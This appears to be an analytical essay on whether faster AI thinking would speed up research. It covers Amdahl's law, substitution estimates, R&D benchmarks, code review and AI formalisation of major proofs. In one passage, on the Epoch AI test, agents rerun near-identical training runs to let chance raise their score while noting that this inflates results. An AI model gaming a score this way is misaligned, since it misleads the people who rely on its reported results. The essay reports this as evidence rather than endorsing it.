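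Those agents ran on models from 2024, and their successors are far stronger. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Newer agents also make better use of long runs. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs in which agents tried to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. The agents had no internet access and started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps. The best human entry took 2,600.

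| Model | Share of the gap closed after 24 hours | Share closed by its best result | Agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7% | 8% | 3.7 days |
| Kimi K2.7 | 7% | 7% | 1.6 days |

Fable 5 achieved twice as much in 8.7 days as in one. If that pattern held, progress would grow with roughly the cube root of time, so working a thousand times as long would achieve about ten times as much. Two data points can't establish that pattern, though. Prime Intellect continued only the most promising runs past the first day, and two runs of the same model could differ by 54 steps at that stage. The times also include the hours the agents' experiments spent training.

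The differences between models are more informative than any single model's curve. Muse Spark gained almost nothing after the first day of a run that lasted nearly four, while Fable kept finding improvements. The models mostly tried similar ideas, but the weaker ones dropped an idea after one bad result or mistook their own programming errors for evidence against it. The stronger ones retested ideas that had failed whenever the recipe changed. The value of extra time therefore depended on the model using it, which is a mild version of Vinge's point about the dog.

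Models have done worse at harder research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model could use 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

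Much of the extra computing went into repeating nearly identical training runs after the agents stopped making progress, so that chance would eventually produce a better score. The agents' own reasoning included the point that this would inflate the results. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in their training data but still did not match it, so a lack of ideas was not their only obstacle. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial reconstruction. Fable 5.1 began to build the method but stopped after several experiments gave negative results.

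The test covered one invention and did not compare different budgets, so it doesn't show how results change as the budget grows. The two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) have the same limitation, but the researchers could watch what agents did with spare time. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days for each, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate credit for experiments. The people who wrote the unpublished papers, who had worked on the questions for months, graded the results. One result received an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other received 1, both clear rejections.

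The agents did all the engineering without help, but left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They rushed through their first exploration in a few hours, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and never fundamentally changed course after that. AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. A second system, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the papers.

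Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the graders knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Still, if an agent stops exploring after ten hours, a faster chip only makes it stop sooner.

### What a fast researcher could do differently

Defenders of the speed argument can reply that none of this describes a human mind. People who think for longer do solve problems that others cannot. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before he proved it, and thousands of mathematicians with one afternoon each probably could not have done the same. Harris assumes that his machine is as good as a team of researchers, so it should be able to tell when to abandon a failed approach.

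Unlike a chess engine searching for longer, a researcher also learns while working. Better methods can help more than a great deal of extra computing. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a 100-megahertz desktop computer from 1994. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. The figure of 60 points per doubling measures an engine's gain from searching longer and excludes any improvements its programmers made by thinking about how to search.

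AI agents already do a little of this. In Prime Intellect's experiment, several noticed without being told that identical training runs gave slightly different results, and they redesigned their tests to allow for it. Kimi K3 built its own tools for making and comparing variants. When single changes stopped helping, Fable began testing pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together. No run produced a fundamentally new method, though, and Prime Intellect could not tell whether the task or a limit of the models was the reason.

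This task had a score, unlike the tasks in the failures that Kirgis and colleagues describe. After every training run, the agents could see whether they had improved, so each extra day gave them more to learn from. Work on an open research question rarely provides such clear feedback, so a mind with millennia to spend on one would need to judge its own progress well. Mathematics may suit a fast mind better, because a computer can check each step of a formal proof.

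Small gains in accuracy can also have large effects on long tasks. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps, and one wrong step ruins it. A mind that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a correct proof in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. So if a mind uses extra thinking time to check each step, a small improvement on a test of single steps can turn a project that would almost certainly fail into one that usually succeeds. But if it cannot find its own errors, a longer chain of steps only gives it more chances to go wrong.

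So we can't infer from results on fixed systems how well a fast researcher would do. But anyone who makes this reply can no longer assume that multiplying speed multiplies output by the same factor. If progress depends on learning and finding new methods, the returns could be more or less than proportional, and we can't tell which from the ratio of transistor speed to neuron speed.

### One fast mind or many slow ones

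The other way to get more thinking done is to divide the work among many minds. In her guide *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace argues that one fast mind should usually do at least as well as a group with the same total thinking time. A group can work in parallel only on tasks it can divide, its members spend time communicating, and none of them thinks faster than they would alone. To her, companies and governments seem slow compared with the people in them. For example, a shop can stop a thief no faster than one employee can, and any cleverness the company adds must have gone into its procedures months or years earlier.

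Grace does not count a group's variety of knowledge as a decisive advantage, because a single fast mind could also try different approaches, one after another. That works if the mind can set aside its old habits. The agents in the case studies had six days to do this but kept to their original approach.

In the discussion below the guide, a commenter called PhilGoetz argued that science has gained little from adding more minds. Using four lists of important advances, he estimated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about as much. That would mean thousands of times more scientists produced roughly the same number of major advances. He had not published the analysis, and the lists may favour old discoveries because their importance has had longer to become clear.

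The reason for the decline matters more for the speed argument than the exact figure. PhilGoetz blamed organisation, arguing that a growing field overlooks most of its own work because scientists can read only so many papers. A single fast mind would largely escape that problem, since it could remember everything it had done. Other commenters thought that earlier scientists had simply made the easy discoveries. One, who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the first experiments needed little more than a flake and a few wires. A few years later, a publishable result required stacking several flawless layers and placing wires on them with great precision. Each of the commenter's own experiments had been much harder than the last. If the main reason for the decline is that easy discoveries run out, a fast mind would also face harder problems over time, and would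 reach them sooner.

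## The parts of research that do not speed up

The graphene researcher's later experiments were hard to carry out as well as hard to think up. A mind running a million times faster than ours could plan the stack of layers in an instant, but someone would still have to place each flake and wire as fast as hands and instruments allow. The time saved depends on how much of the work was thinking.

### Amdahl's law

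Computer engineers have a formula for this. Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that can run in parallel, so the other parts limit the gain. The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose that a project takes a time *T*, that pure thought fills a share *p* of it, and that a machine thinks *s* times faster than a person. The thinking now takes *pT*/*s*, while everything else still takes (1 − *p*)*T*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

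output speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

In a ten-month project with nine months of thinking and one month of laboratory work, *p* is 0.9. A machine that thinks 100 times faster does the thinking in under three days, and the whole project goes 9.2 times faster. A machine that thinks a million times faster does the thinking in 24 seconds, but the laboratory work still takes a month, so the project goes only ten times faster.

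| Share of time that is thought | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 10,000 times faster | Thinking a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.98 | just under 2 | just under 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 9.99 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 909 | 999 |
| 100% | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the ten-month project, once thinking is nine times faster, the laboratory work takes up half of the remaining time. Further speedups act on a shrinking part of the total. Raising the thinking speedup from 100 to a million adds only 9% to the output speedup, while keeping it at 100 and raising the share of thought in the project from 90% to 99% multiplies the output speedup by more than five. So whether chips speed up thought 10,000 times or ten million times makes little difference to the date of a result, unless everything other than thought takes up less than about a ten-thousandth of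 the project.

If thinking took up nine-tenths of the research team's time in Harris's example, and only the thinking sped up, the machine would produce ten weeks of results in a week instead of 20,000 years of results. A six-month lead would equal five years of work instead of 500,000.

The law assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the amount of each kind of work stays the same. In real projects, however, people often think while an experiment is running, and speeding up that thinking saves no time. A fast mind can also work on other projects while it waits, which raises its total output but does not produce any single result sooner.

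### Waiting for the world

In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog, The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the title word for the belief that thinking alone can solve problems. He was criticizing a scenario much like Yudkowsky's week-long route to molecular machines. Kelly argued that nobody can work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about everything biologists have written. Someone has to do the experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because cell metabolism is slow. He added that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

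Kelly suspected that thinking might be only a small part of science. If it took a fifth of research time, even infinitely fast thinking would make research only 1.25 times faster, which is hard to reconcile with his hope that AI will significantly accelerate discovery. His examples show that some waiting is unavoidable, but not how much.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is far more optimistic about AI but still expects limits of this kind. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. When something else limits progress, he argues, adding intelligence does as little good as hiring more pilots for an air force that has run out of planes. The limits he lists are the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic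 to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

In biology, Amodei guesses that these machines would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one. The difference comes from serial depth in the laboratory. Many experiments can run side by side, but some must wait for the results of others, and each takes time to run. If a treatment needs three rounds of trials, one after another, and each takes a year, the trials will take three years however many minds are working on them.

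Much of Amodei's tenfold acceleration comes from running projects in parallel, and he does not derive the figure from Amdahl's law. The law would give the same figure if thought took up 91% of the time and the machines thought 100 times faster.

A fast mind would also have to wait for other people. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, asks readers to picture AI all over the world deciding and acting ten million times faster than people, so that it experiences ten million years in one calendar year. He uses slow motion to convey how we would look to it. A commenter asked whether the actions would really be that fast, since motors and other moving parts become hard to control below a certain time scale, and signals cannot travel faster than light. At ten million times human speed, the machine's own robots would look nearly frozen to it, as people would. A half-second movement of a robot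 arm would seem to take 58 days, and a flash of light sent halfway around the world would seem to take almost eight days.

Manufacturing is slower still. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself to play chess, Go and shogi at a superhuman level in less than 24 hours each. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Magnus Vinding points out that it relied on hardware that had taken decades to develop, and asks how much faster a team of sped-up brain emulations could have developed that hardware. He answers "hardly anywhere close to twice as fast", because people would still have had to dig up, refine and transport the materials and assemble the machines.

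By Amdahl's law, an answer below two means that thought took less than half the time. Vinding doesn't break down the time to support this, and designing chips and the machines that make them is largely mental work. His better evidence is that much of modern machine learning uses ideas from decades earlier, which weren't practical until computers were powerful enough to run them. Faster thinking would not have brought those ideas into use any sooner.

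In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the novelist Ramez Naam uses Intel as a test case. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then run the software that helps design the next generation. If faster computation led directly to faster progress, each generation should have arrived sooner than the last, but the time chips took to double in performance stayed roughly constant.

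The example is weaker evidence than it looks. Naam blames the growing difficulty of the problems rather than time spent waiting, and each generation probably was harder to design than the last. Faster processors also sped up only the work that processors did. Intel's engineers still thought at human speed, so their thinking may have been one of the slow steps. A machine that could do everything the engineers did would remove that step, but the factories would still be slow.

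### Thought in place of computing power

In AI research, the slow and expensive experiments are mostly training runs. Thinking faster does not make a training run finish sooner, but it may reduce the number of runs a laboratory needs. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is zero, thought and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions. If σ is between zero and one, adding thought without adding experiments helps only up to a limit, and if σ is one or more, there is no limit.

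A common formula for combining the two is

research effort = (0.3 × *E*^*r* + 0.7 × *C*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

*E* is the amount of experimental resources and *C* is the amount of thought, both as multiples of today's level. The weight of 0.7 comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which cites figures that put labour at about 70% of research and development spending. When σ is one half, *r* is −1, and if *E* also stays at 1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law with *p* = 0.7. The table shows how research effort changes as thought increases and experimental resources stay fixed.

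| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 100 times as much thought | A million times as much thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 25 | 16,000 |
| 2.58 | 58 | 560,000 |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the σ = 1 case and adds terms for diminishing returns. It also allows for a lag of a few years between increased research effort and new technology, which would delay the acceleration but not cancel it. With the same 70% weight on thought, a million-fold increase in thought can multiply research effort by anything from 1 (no change) to 560,000, depending on σ.

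The highest and lowest values in the table are both real estimates from the same paper, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in that time. If computing and staff can easily replace each other, the companies should have responded by using far more computing per employee. They did, and this model gives a σ of 2.58.

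The second model uses the number of experiments instead of the raw amount of computing. A company that wants to improve its largest models has to test ideas on models of nearly that size, and those grew so quickly that the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing. On this view, they did so because researchers' work could not replace experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible under the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

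Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points and do not choose between the two models. The first has better data behind it, but adding the size of the companies' training runs to the equation changed the answer, which should not have happened if the model were correct. The second depends heavily on a guess. Few companies publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed much over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, the second badly so.

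*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing and final training runs took 10%. The paper, whose nine authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the pair's earlier findings on substitution inconclusive. It proposes an experiment in which AI companies would give randomly chosen teams more staff or more computing and compare the results. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff or twice the computing.

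Cunningham and colleagues also try to work around the missing number. They ask how much AI must raise the productivity of AI research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They estimate that making training algorithms about 2.7 times more efficient adds 6.5 points to the index. To sustain the acceleration, those 6.5 points must also make research about 2.7 times more productive, a gain of roughly 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of their own productivity that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They call the calculation very rough and think the gain has been rising.

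Tasks that only people can do are a separate bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, with people doing whatever AI cannot. Cheaper or faster AI helps with the tasks it can already do, but only more capable AI reduces the number left to people. The model omits experimental computing by design, so it describes the best case for speeding up research through faster thinking.

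### Twice the code

Software is a good place to look for these limits because AI already writes much of the code and companies record every step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The chief measured output by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. By April 2026, the monthly average per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3.

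Only part of this was due to AI. He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI use, based on comparing developers with their own earlier output and with their coworkers in the same month. The changes had become larger, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was 44% in code collections started since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, where the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no gain.

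Each change normally needs a review before it becomes part of the product. The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer faced twice as many. The company kept the queue from growing by giving most of the extra reviewing to AI, which went from checking 19% of changes to 84%. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is mildly reassuring, but He and colleagues did not measure how much the extra code accomplished.

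So human review was a slow step, as Amdahl's law would suggest, and the company reduced the delay by changing its way of working. Other teams may be doing the same. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), interviews with developers suggest that a growing volume of changes pushes teams towards AI review, though the survey data cannot establish the cause.

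AI tools have increased the amount of finished software much less than the amount of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that the tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, MIT Sloan reports, while the same developers started 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases. If these increases were speedups, Amdahl's law would imply that coding is 36% of the work behind a release, and that instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. This calculation is only an illustration, because the study measured amounts of work, not how long each stage took, and some of the extra code may have been less valuable.

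Counts of code alone can therefore mislead. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found 16.46 million public code changes credited to AI tools in September 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, but could not determine how much additional usable software they produced.

### Ways around the slow steps

Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays fixed, but a clever researcher would change it. One reader of Amodei's essay doubted that anyone could be confident that his bottlenecks are unavoidable. Amodei largely agrees. He expects limits to constrain progress tightly at first and then less as intelligence finds ways around them, though not around the laws of physics. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) argues instead that human imperfections and existing institutions and laws will slow progress more than Amodei thinks.

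Better choices can avoid a lot of waiting. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half the progress in biology. Many of these could have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The delay came from a missing idea, not a long experiment, so faster or better thinking could have shortened it. The same few scientists tend to make such discoveries repeatedly, which Amodei takes as a sign of skill rather than luck. He may be right, but looking back at the successes makes them seem easier to find than they were.

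A good researcher can also learn more from a smaller experiment. If a training run a thousandth of the full size predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can test 1,000 ideas with the computing needed for one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu assume in their second model that this skill stays constant. An AI that kept getting better at it would need less and less computing for each discovery, so a shortage of computing would limit research less, even if experiments remained essential.

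Simulation replaces some experiments entirely. DeepMind's program AlphaFold can predict in minutes or hours the shapes of many proteins that once took months to work out in a laboratory. Kelly had objected before AlphaFold that people must still test a simulation against the real process, which runs at its own pace. AlphaFold fits both sides of the argument. It was trained on structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, but once it worked, nobody had to repeat that work for each new protein.

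Amodei argues that clinical trials, which involve law, bureaucracy and human bodies, are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs only about a ninth as many. The COVID vaccines won approval in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. Better drugs would therefore have shorter trials. A treatment for ageing would still be hard to test, because its benefits take decades to appear, unless someone found an early sign in the body that reliably predicted them.

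Fast thinkers could also speed up the equipment. If everything other than thought goes *k* times faster, the formula becomes

output speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*)/*k* + *p*/*s*).

If thinking takes 90% of research time and becomes a million times faster, research output speeds up by a factor of about 10. Making laboratories work ten times faster as well raises that factor to about 100, which no further increase in the speed of thought could do.

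Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates how quickly physical work might accelerate. AI would first direct human workers, watching them through cameras and advising each one, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Then robots would build more robots. Each year, American factories produce goods worth roughly half the value of their buildings and machines, which suggests that they could double themselves in about two years if they produced only more buildings and machines. Forethought expects the first doubling to take about a year with AI managing the factories around the clock, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots. Much later, very small machines might double in days or weeks, as populations of fruit flies and rats can.

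These estimates rest on rough analogies, and they assume AI that can control robots as well as people control their bodies. Even so, Forethought expects growth in physical capacity to start later than growth in thinking and to be slower. A mind running a million times faster than ours would experience the first doubling of physical capacity as a million-year wait. The limits on output would keep rising, but factories would determine how fast for a long time.

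Mathematics and some theoretical work need no factories, cell cultures or patients, and AI agents have already put very long proofs into a form that computers can check. But even here, a million-fold speedup would be hard to achieve in full. To keep just half of it, mathematicians could spend no more than a millionth of their time on anything but thought. That is 32 seconds a year for reading referees' reports, talking to slower colleagues and waiting for a computer. For a mind 100 times faster than a person, the limit is more than three and a half days a year.

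## How much faster AI systems have done human work

Mathematicians spend less time waiting than most researchers, so their field is a good place to look for large speedups. In 2026, teams of AI agents formalised two very long proofs, which means they translated them into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Formalisation is slow work for people because a published proof leaves out obvious steps and builds on centuries of earlier results, and Lean requires both. Other agents found a new attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages.

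Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes one attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem, and Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes a later one. The figures for the other two projects come from Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

| Work | Elapsed time | AI agents | Nearest human figure | Human help |
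|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, August 2026 | 11 days | Dozens | A five-year grant for part of the proof | Occasional priorities and encouragement |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | 28.7 hours | 1,000 | The same grant | 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first run |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 24 days | Dozens | Six years for one 255-page part | A starting plan and direction from staff |
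| Attack on HAWK | 60 hours | Several | Two years of expert review that missed it | One researcher, mostly managing the project |

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Wiles's proof, published in 1995, runs to 129 pages. Anthropic's agents started on a simplified version of the proof in the early hours of 7 August 2026 and finished at ten in the evening on 17 August. In that time they proved 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines of Lean. Staff took another two days to recompile everything and build it as a single project.

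Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads the human effort, which has funding from October 2024 to September 2029. Five years is 166 times as long as 11 days, but it is the length of a grant, not a measurement of how long the work takes. During the grant, Buzzard's team plans only to reduce the theorem to deep results known by the late 1980s, which it will assume for now. A complete human proof would take longer, so in this respect 166 is too low.

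In another respect it is too high. Buzzard's team writes general theorems for other mathematicians to read and reuse, while the agents proved only the special cases they needed. A human team that delivered the agents' proof would also still have much of its work left to do. Claude, the model behind the agents, later listed the proof's weaknesses. Roughly 40% of the theorems it states are exact copies of others in the proof, and 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs after an update to Lean and Mathlib.

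The 11 days also exclude some preparation. Anthropic reports that several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state, although those attempts supplied about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform designed at Columbia University that maps which statements depend on which. They also built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and one other.

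The agents' own time estimates are not a reliable substitute for a human baseline. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major theorem, and they finished it that evening. An agent estimated that another step would take "weeks", but it took two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because a proof from two days earlier already contained the hard part. Dividing one week by that time gives a speedup of 74, but the estimate was an agent's guess, and nobody timed a person on the same step.

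### Three and a half centuries in 24 days

The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote its proof, which is probably the longest in mathematics, and nobody has formalised it by hand. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a record of discussions among Lean users, one participant thought it would be "hopeless" for people to try, because the proof is so long. The time people would need therefore has to be estimated by scaling up from a smaller project.

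The best candidate is the odd order theorem, which is itself a part of the classification. Walter Feit and John Thompson proved it in 1963 in an article of 255 pages. Georges Gonthier's team needed six years to formalise it, as Gonthier and colleagues recount in *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* (2013). If the time grows in proportion to the number of pages, the whole classification would take

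15,000 pages ÷ 255 pages × 6 years = 353 team-years.

Axiom's agents took 24 days, which is about 5,400 times faster.

Each of these inputs is uncertain. Axiom puts the proof at roughly 15,000 pages, but Scientific American notes that some people say it is closer to 10,000, which would lower the estimate to 235 team-years and the speedup to about 3,600. Gonthier's team also worked mainly from two later books that revised Feit and Thompson's argument, so 255 pages is only a rough measure of what the team formalised.

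The six years are a bigger problem. Gonthier's team spent part of that time building general libraries of algebra, which a project 59 times as long would have to build only once. If the libraries took four years and the proof itself took two, the classification would take 4 + 59 × 2 = 122 team-years, and the speedup would be about 1,900. With 10,000 pages instead of 15,000, the speedup would be about 1,250.

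Page counts are also an unreliable measure. The same rule gives three years for Wiles's 129 pages, but Buzzard's grant runs longer than that and doesn't cover the full proof. Wiles's pages depend on many others, including a 154-page article by Barry Mazur. The rule should work better within group theory. A participant in the Zulip Chat Archive described the classification as thousands of results about finite groups, whereas the proof of Fermat's theorem draws on algebra, analysis, topology and geometry.

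Lines of code would be a worse unit, because their number depends heavily on how concisely the agents write. The second machine proof of Fermat's theorem was only a seventh as long as the first. Gonthier's team wrote more than 150,000 lines and Axiom's agents wrote 43.1 million, so counting lines would suggest 1,700 team-years of work and a speedup of 26,000.

A speedup of about 1,000 to 5,000 times therefore seems reasonable for the classification, measured in a team's calendar time. The agents had human help. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 31 contributors, four of them core, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, and the agents received an initial blueprint. Even if all 31 people had worked throughout the 24 days, their work would total only two person-years.

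The work also involved more than translation. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the proof had to depart from the published record. The most serious involved a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the major steps. The finished proof avoids the problem by using a different argument.

### Agents, hours and speed

A speedup of 5,400 for a whole project does not mean that any single agent thinks 5,400 times faster than a mathematician. The figure combines three ratios:

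project speedup = (agents ÷ people) × (hours per agent ÷ hours per person) × (work per agent-hour ÷ work per person-hour).

The agents' longer hours account for a factor of 4.4, the ratio of the hours in a calendar year to those in a working year. Gonthier's paper has 15 authors, but if the equivalent of five people worked full-time for the six years and Axiom used 50 agents, the difference in numbers accounts for another factor of ten. That leaves a factor of about 120 for how much more work each agent did per hour than a person.

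This last figure depends heavily on the guesses about team size. It falls to about 60 with five people and 99 agents, and rises to almost 800 with 15 people and 24 agents. The lower estimates of the total speedup would reduce all these figures by up to three-quarters.

The remaining factor also reflects differences other than thinking speed. Gonthier's team started in 2006, with older tools and smaller libraries. The agents had modern Lean and Mathlib, and their models had probably been trained on Gonthier's published proof. A person working today would also be faster than one in 2006, but nobody has measured by how much.

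The two runs at Fermat's theorem give a better view of what more agents can do, because the goal was the same and Anthropic counted the tokens. The elapsed time is

time = tokens needed ÷ (number of agents × tokens per second from each).

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Output tokens | 6 billion | 2 billion |
| Tokens per second, whole team | 6,300 | 19,400 |
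| Tokens per second, each agent | At least 64 | 19 |

The second run was 9.2 times faster. It used about a third as many tokens and generated them about three times as fast. It needed fewer tokens partly because Martin's team gave the agents 59 intermediate statements to aim for, the final theorem, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the first run had already proved. A better model may also have wasted fewer tokens.

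The second run produced more writing because it used more agents. Even if "dozens" meant 99 in the first run, the second had ten times as many, and each wrote less than a third as fast on average. The second run's model was no slower. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) puts its output speed at up to 30% above that of Fable 5.1, which was roughly comparable to the model in the first run. The agents probably spent much of their time waiting for Lean to check a proof, for the lead agent to assign work or for other agents to finish a statement they needed.

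Formalisation suits large teams unusually well because a mathematician or an agent can split a theorem into smaller statements, and anyone can prove one of them without knowing how the others work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another like tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs. They do worse as long-term colleagues with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Hardware can still limit work that divides well. More than half of Martin's earlier runs with 100 agents on a single shared machine had to be stopped or restarted because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

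A single agent would have been far slower. At 54 tokens a second, a typical speed for a leading model, it would have needed three and a half years of continuous writing to produce the first run's six billion tokens, not much less than the length of Buzzard's grant. It might have needed fewer tokens because it would not have had to coordinate with other agents, but running many agents at once still accounted for most of the difference between years and days.

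Within three months, Anthropic increased its speedup over Buzzard's five years from 166 times to about 1,500 times. The gain came from adding agents and supplying some of the lemmas, not from the chips in each machine becoming nine times faster.

### Finding something new

The agents translated a known proof, so they did not have to find one, which took Wiles seven years. He announced his proof in 1993, and after a reviewer found a gap, he needed another year to repair it, partly with Richard Taylor's help. The agents knew from the start that the theorem was true and had a detailed written guide to proving it. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard says the result shows what formalisation can now do but reveals nothing about mathematics.

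HAWK, a digital signature scheme, is a better test of discovery. It was designed so that even a quantum computer could not forge signatures, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years as a candidate for a US standard. Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind it. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours, within a week of work by one researcher and several agents, and cost about $100,000. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

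Two years is 292 times as long as 60 hours, but that ratio is not a speedup in the usual sense, because the reviewers never finished the task. They may have spent far less than two years of working time on HAWK, and they were looking for any weakness. A specialist who concentrated on this one idea might have needed months or only days. Earlier researchers had already proved that an efficient way to find such a symmetry would allow an attack, so part of the approach was known here too.

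Famous open problems raise the same difficulty. Anthropic announced in July 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. Mathematicians did not spend 87 uninterrupted years on it, and nobody knows how much longer they would have needed. The age of an unsolved problem is good evidence that it is hard, but it does not measure how long a person would take to solve it.

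Using several agents on HAWK helped in a way that a single faster agent might not have. Two agents investigated the key idea. One rejected it too early, but the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until both agreed that the attack was sound.

In a second project, Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model needed about a week and a billion tokens. In the first runs it kept responding that there was nothing to find, and a researcher had to tell it repeatedly not to settle for an easier target. The researchers were not cryptographers, and two of them then spent nearly a month checking the method before they were confident that it was correct.

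If the month of checking was 30 days, discovery and checking together took 37 days, so an instant discovery would have saved only 19% of the time. The HAWK attack was quicker to confirm because anyone can run it from start to finish and see whether it recovers the key. Formal proofs in Lean have a similar advantage.

### Answers that someone has to check

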